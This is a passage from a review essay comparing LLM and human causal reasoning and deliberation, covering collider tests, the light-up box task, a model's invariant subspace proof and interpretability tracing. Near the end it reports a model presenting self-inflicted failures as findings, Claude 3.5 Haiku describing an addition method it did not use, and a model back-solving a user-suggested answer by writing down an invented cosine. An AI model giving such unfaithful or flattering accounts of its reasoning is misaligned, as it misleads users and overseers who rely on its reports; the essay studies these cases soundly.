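To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence produced activity further in the direction *v*. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. In the set used to find *v*, sentences from all four categories were about equally rare in ordinary text, so the models probably weren't just recognizing familiar phrases.

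The method's predictions also reflected people's uncertainty. For example, 53% of people said someone could stay awake for five days, and the researchers predicted 67% from Gemma's internal activity. For five hours, 100% of people said it was possible and the prediction was 94%. For five years, the figures were 5% and 25%. Predictions based on the probability of the sentences stayed near 60% for all three durations.

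Tiehen accepts that if his argument is sound, it also means that LLMs cannot grasp intuitive physics, so these results count against him to some extent. They don't refute Pearl, because a model could learn from people that fire doesn't chill drinks, and sorting events into categories is much easier than calculating P(Y|do(X)) for a new system.

Pearl's premise also fits LLMs less well than it once did, because developers now train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. A model that changes a line of code and then gets a failing test result has intervened and observed the effect. This might also partly answer Gopnik, though the model usually works on problems its developers set, while a child playing with blocks chooses what to try.

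### Are intuition and deliberation separate systems?

The psychologist Wim De Neys argued in a 2023 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that the usual division between intuition and deliberation is wrong. Many theories assume that people can reach some correct answers only by deliberating. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the experiments De Neys relies on, people first answer such problems under a deadline while remembering something else, then answer again with as much time as they want. Many of those who end up with the right answer already had it the first time.

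De Neys also asks how people know when to start deliberating. If people intuited only the wrong answer, nothing would prompt them to check it. He proposes that people have several intuitions at once, some of them logical, and deliberate when none is clearly stronger than the others. He keeps the distinction between fast and slow thinking but denies that each produces its own kind of answer.

Sloman can accept much of this. He says that a formal system becomes intuitive with enough practice, which would explain correct first answers. His 1996 case for two systems rested on people holding two contradictory answers at once, as in the Linda problem, and that can happen whichever system produces the correct answer. But on De Neys's proposal, two competing intuitions could also leave someone drawn to both answers. Sloman's evidence therefore seems to show at least two processes without showing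 that they belong to different systems.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, started from the fact that people learn categories defined by a simple rule better when they see one category at a time, but learn other categories better from a random mixture. Psychologists have often explained this difference by proposing two learning systems.

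Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects in one network. When the network learned only by adjusting its connections, it did better with mixed examples, because learning the second category overwrote the first. After practice on many other tasks, it could also learn from examples in its input without changing its connections, and then it did better with one category at a time. The practice tasks all had simple rules and presented one category at a time, which may have helped produce the second effect. But LLMs without this training showed a similar advantage on another rule-based task.

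Sloman could reply that two ways of computing can share the same hardware, as they must in the brain. But he could then no longer infer how LLMs think from how they learn, because a network that learns by association can acquire a second way of learning that behaves much more like following a rule.

### What does understanding require?

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same experimental results, because people mean different things by "understanding". In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish two main accounts. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a representation of causes, while on an ability-based account it depends on what the system can do.

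They compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates

d = ½ × g × t²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets only 76% right. Someone who equates understanding with test scores would have to say that LOOK-UP understands falling better. On a model-based account EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time.

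But the choice of abilities matters a great deal. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, ties understanding to answering questions about what would happen if things had been different. EQUATION predicts that the object would fall half as far if gravity were half as strong, while LOOK-UP has no entry for this case. If the test includes enough questions of this kind, EQUATION also scores higher on ability, and the two accounts lead to largely the same conclusion.

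Pearl and Mitchell seem closest to a model-based account, since both ask whether a system has causal models. Gopnik also cares how the system got them, which resembles a further requirement discussed by Chen and colleagues, that understanding must have the right history. Sloman's work fits more than one account. In his experiments on the knowledge illusion, he asks people to explain a mechanism, which tests an ability. But he treats awareness as the sign of deliberation, which comes close to requiring conscious experience, another possible requirement that Chen and colleagues list.

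Chen and colleagues also point out that the system that understands something can be more than a single person or machine. One can ask whether GPT-4 understands a logic problem by itself, or whether GPT-4 and the person guiding it understand the problem together. Sloman and Fernbach's community of knowledge is a joint system like the latter.

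## What tests show about causal reasoning and deliberation in models

For decades, psychologists have written causal puzzles for people. Many of these puzzles use only text, so researchers can give them to an LLM almost unchanged. Sloman helped write one of the first sets that researchers used this way.

### Mops, pencils and whistles

In 2004, Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Sloman proposed that people's concept of an artifact such as a mop contains a small causal model. In this model, the reason someone made the object affects its physical structure, and the user's goal affects what the user does with it. Structure and action determine whether the object does its job. If people think this way, they should care little about the object's history or the user's goal once they know its structure and the user's action, because history and goal matter only through their effects on structure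 and action.

The psychologists tested this with stories. In the normal mop story, Jane makes an object from thick cloth and a four-foot stick so that she can wipe up a spill, and John later uses it on some spilled water. Each of the other versions changes one thing:

- **History:** the cloth gets stuck to the stick by accident while Jane is cleaning the attic.
- **Goal:** John picks the object up absent-mindedly while looking for food.
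- **Structure:** the bundle is made of plastic bags.
- **Action:** John presses the bare end of the stick against the water.

Participants rated whether the object was a mop, whether the story illustrated what a mop is for, and whether John wiped up the water. The object's structure had the largest effect on the first rating. On the other two, the plastic bags and the bare stick lowered ratings much more than the accident or the absent-mindedness did.

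Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, gave the same stories to two OpenAI models. On the 7-point scale that people had used, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.67 for GPT-3. GPT-3's correlation rose to 0.81 when it could answer yes or no, but it still matched the theory's prediction about which change should matter more in only four of six comparisons, compared with three expected from guessing.

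GPT-3 correctly answered 13 of 15 simple questions about the three objects, and responded that a mop made of unabsorbent materials wouldn't work. But it didn't consistently apply such facts to a story about an unusual mop, roughly as one would expect from a system with good intuition and little deliberation. GPT-4 didn't have this problem, at least with these objects.

One of GPT-3's apparent mistakes was probably due to a flaw in the story. A man whispers his dog's name into a shell instead of blowing the shell like a whistle, and the psychologists assumed that the dog wouldn't come. GPT-3 predicted that it would, which seems reasonable. When Musker and Pavlick had the man whisper a random word instead, GPT-3 predicted that the dog would stay away.

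Musker and Pavlick were cautious about GPT-4's success. Psychologists generally assume that people do well on such tests because their concepts are grounded in the physical world. If a model without that grounding gives the same answers, those answers can't prove that people's concepts are grounded. A failure is easier to interpret, because it suggests that the model lacks something people use.

### Two causes and one effect

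A harder test uses a collider, in which two independent causes share one effect. Suppose that an alarm sounds whenever the front door or the back door is open, and never otherwise. Each door is open with probability 0.5, whatever the other one is doing. There are four equally likely combinations, and the alarm sounds in three of them. The front door is open in two of those three, so

P(front open | alarm) = 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3

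Now someone reports that the back door is open. That leaves two combinations, and the front door is open in one:

P(front open | alarm, back open) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 1/2

This drop from 2/3 to 1/2 is called explaining away. The open back door already accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence about the front door. If the back door had been closed, the front door would certainly have been open.

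Before anyone hears the alarm, knowing whether the back door is open doesn't help predict whether the front door is open. Treating the doors as related then is a Markov violation. Someone who reasons by association is likely to make both mistakes, because they remember open doors and alarms together, so noticing one makes the others seem more likely.

In 2013, Juhwa Park and Sloman studied Markov violations in other causal structures, including one cause with two effects. Suppose smoking damages a person's lungs and drains their bank account. If we already know that someone smokes, we learn nothing more about their lungs from their bank balance. Park and Sloman found that people tend to respect this kind of independence when the two effects have different mechanisms and to violate it when they share one. Violating it can be sensible, since the absence of one effect may be a sign that something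 has blocked the shared mechanism. So people sometimes violate the Markov condition because they know more about the causes than the diagram shows.

Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann (2017) tested how 48 New York University undergraduates reason about colliders, in which two causes share an effect. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. When the students didn't know about the effect, they mistakenly rated one cause as more likely if the other was present. When they knew the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present should have made them rate the other as less likely (called "explaining away"), but it lowered their ratings only slightly.

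Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to four models in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, treating the presence of one cause as evidence for the other. They also violated independence more than the students. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent.

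The researchers then fitted a causal model to each set of answers. It matched GPT-4o's and Claude's answers better than the students' (correlations of 0.88 and 0.89, against 0.78). But the language models relied more on prior knowledge of economics, weather and society. The strengths of the two causes differed by an average of 0.12 for the students and at least 0.45 for every language model, though nothing in the stories indicated that one cause was stronger.

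Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models, with two simple measures:

explaining away = P(C₁ | E, C₂ absent) − P(C₁ | E, C₂ present)

Markov violation = | P(C₁ | C₂ present) − P(C₁ | C₂ absent) |

For the alarm, explaining away is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the Markov violation is 0. The students scored only about 0.1 on explaining away. Most models scored well above that, and most had Markov violations close to 0, but a minority made the same mistakes as the students.

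The students' figure of 0.1 isn't necessarily an error, because nobody told them how strong the causes were. If each open door set off the alarm only half the time, and the alarm also went off with probability 0.3 for unrelated reasons, the correct figure would be about 0.12. Their slider also started at 50, which may have pulled their answers closer together. Markov violations are harder to justify, since independent causes remain independent however weak they are.

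Most of the models also took the stated causes more literally than the students did. The researchers measured this by taking the average strength of the causes and subtracting the estimated probability that the effect happens without either cause. The perfect alarm scores 1 and the unreliable one scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1, and most models scored higher than the students, who seem to have allowed for causes outside the story, as is often wise in real life. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider other causes, so this difference may partly reflect how people and models read the instructions.

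To make it harder for the models to rely on remembered facts, the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". They also padded some prompts with irrelevant sentences, for example about interest rates. The padding weakened explaining away in many models and led to more Markov violations, though still fewer than the students made. Asking for a chain of thought largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any condition, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much steadier when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers didn't test people on the renamed or padded versions, so we don't know whether people would have done better than the models.

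These results are some evidence against the idea that LLMs have only intuition. A purely associative model should be at least as prone to Markov violations as the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro fit that prediction, but most of the newer models don't. The newer models could still be completing a familiar pattern, learned from the many textbook explanations of colliders in their training data. The random strings rule out remembered facts about cities and religion, but they don't rule out this explanation, because the structure of the problem is unchanged and the prompt specifies that each cause can bring about the effect independently.

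That reply creates a problem for Sloman, though. The students' ratings were probably mostly intuitive, and if so, language models that avoid the students' mistakes do not model human intuition very well here. If the students were deliberating, most of the language models did it better. Either way, the evidence is limited to answers to questions about one small causal model that someone else supplied.

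### Finding a rule by experiment

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had people and models discover the causal structure for themselves. Their task is a version of the light-up box that Gopnik, a co-author, has used with children. Players get a machine and four objects, two of which are special. In some games either special object turns the machine on, and in others the machine needs both. Players test any combinations they like, stop when they want, then identify the special objects and the rule.

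Adults usually do badly on the "both" rule when they only watch. In this study, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects under this rule, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. This fits Lagnado and Sloman's finding that people learn causes better by intervening, and it suggests that planning a test helps little unless people see its result.

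For each model and for adults who ran their own tests, the table gives the share of games in which they got both the objects and the rule right. The last column includes only successful games.

| Player | "Either" rule | "Both" rule | Average tests, "both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10.9 |
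| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) | 12.0 |

Most of the models shared adults' weakness, a bias towards "either" rules, and had it more strongly, but GPT-5 beat the average adult on both rules. GX-Chen and colleagues had found this bias in 2025, and *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) contrasts it with young children's more open-minded exploration.

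Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers. But they chose that group for its perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten its accuracy. Comparing efficiency is more informative. A methodical player can solve any "both" game in eight tests by trying each object alone, which does nothing, and then leaving out one of the four objects at a time. The machine stays off only when one of the two special objects is missing. The six top performers averaged 8.5 tests, so GPT-5's 10.4 leaves some room for improvement, as does the average successful adult's 11.2. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini look more efficient, but their figures come from the few games they won.

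When models got the objects wrong, they usually misclassified just one. People's mistakes were more varied. Under the "both" rule, 16% of the adults got the objects and the rule wrong.

GPT-5's result is evidence against the strongest reading of Gopnik's argument, that models can't find new causes by acting on the world. It is weaker evidence about the kind of exploration she values most, because the researchers chose the objects and set the question, and the machine responded clearly every time.

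### A proof and some research projects

Sloman's claim about deliberation applies to all formal systems, not just causal ones. A year after his SecureTalk interview, a model solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

A spinning globe keeps one line in place, its axis. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind physicists use, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself.

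The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research version of Claude found the proof on November 14, 2026, and Anthropic published it on December 2 after its researchers had confirmed the argument. The five-page proof builds an operator as the limit of simpler ones, assumes that the operator has a nontrivial invariant subspace and derives a contradiction. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), published by Go Check Yourself, outsiders ran the formal version through three proof checkers, which all accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

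Claude can't have remembered the answer, because nobody had published a proof. Some of the mathematics it could have read claimed the opposite. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that such a subspace always exists, then withdrew their paper because of a gap in the argument, and Per Enflo made the same claim in 2023. Claude did get help from a construction in an OpenAI result on an easier version of the problem, which it read while working on the proof. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks separate, whereas Claude's links copies of the same block through small changes. Human mathematicians build on each other's work in much the same way, as Sloman's idea of a community of knowledge would suggest.

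A proof checker examines only the finished steps. Its result doesn't show whether Claude planned them or found them after thousands of bad ideas, or whether Claude was aware of them. But if deliberation means applying a formal system correctly over many steps, it is hard to argue that the best models are far behind people.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on less tidy work, using tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

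An example from the previous round, in Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), is a collider: a blank answer can come from a weak model or from a tight limit on its output. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Since GPT-6 Astra had set the limit itself, it should have used the limit to explain away much of the apparent weakness. A model that can solve a collider described in a prompt may still fail to recognize one in its own experiment.

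Inventing a method also seems to be hard for models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement.

Feedback probably explains part of the difference from mathematics. A proof checker rejects a bad step immediately, while a poor research plan can look fine until someone with experience reads it. The models were also different. Anthropic's internal model found the proof, while Epoch tested other models.

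Relying on a first attempt looks like weak deliberation in Sloman's sense, because his rule-based system is supposed to suppress a tempting first answer when there is a better one. Reusing old ideas is more ambiguous, since someone can deliberate carefully and still have nothing original to say. Epoch graded only the finished work, so its scores can't separate weak deliberation from a lack of original ideas. It also compared the models with professionals doing their own jobs, a test most people would fail too.

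### How a model adds

None of these tests addresses awareness of the process, which Sloman treats as the main sign of deliberation. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their examples was 36 + 59, similar to the 36 + 25 that Sloman uses to illustrate deliberation.

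The model added the two numbers using separate groups of internal pathways. One group estimated that the answer was somewhere in the low nineties. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described a method it had not used: adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

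This is probably the best evidence for Sloman's view. The model described a different method from the one it had used to reach the answer. It had presumably learned to add by getting better at predicting text that contained sums, and learned to explain addition from people describing the school method, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

The model gave that answer without writing out any steps, and written steps can matter. In the same study, the researchers found a case where the model did carry out the calculation it wrote down. In another case, the problem included a cosine that the model couldn't work out, and the user suggested a final answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote down a value for the cosine that would lead to it. Both written solutions looked like ordinary reasoning, and the researchers could tell them apart only by tracing the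 model's internal activity. This tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is also a small one from 2024.

People misreport their reasoning too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12%, but none mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

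This makes Claude's mistaken account less strange, but it doesn't make the account evidence of deliberation. People who add 36 and 59 on paper can usually describe what they did, whereas the shoppers were wrong about a choice they had made intuitively. Claude was also wrong about how it added, so in this respect its addition is more like the shoppers' choice than a sum on paper. A bookkeeper who sees at a glance that the answer is 95 might also describe carrying the 1, because she learned to add that way at school.
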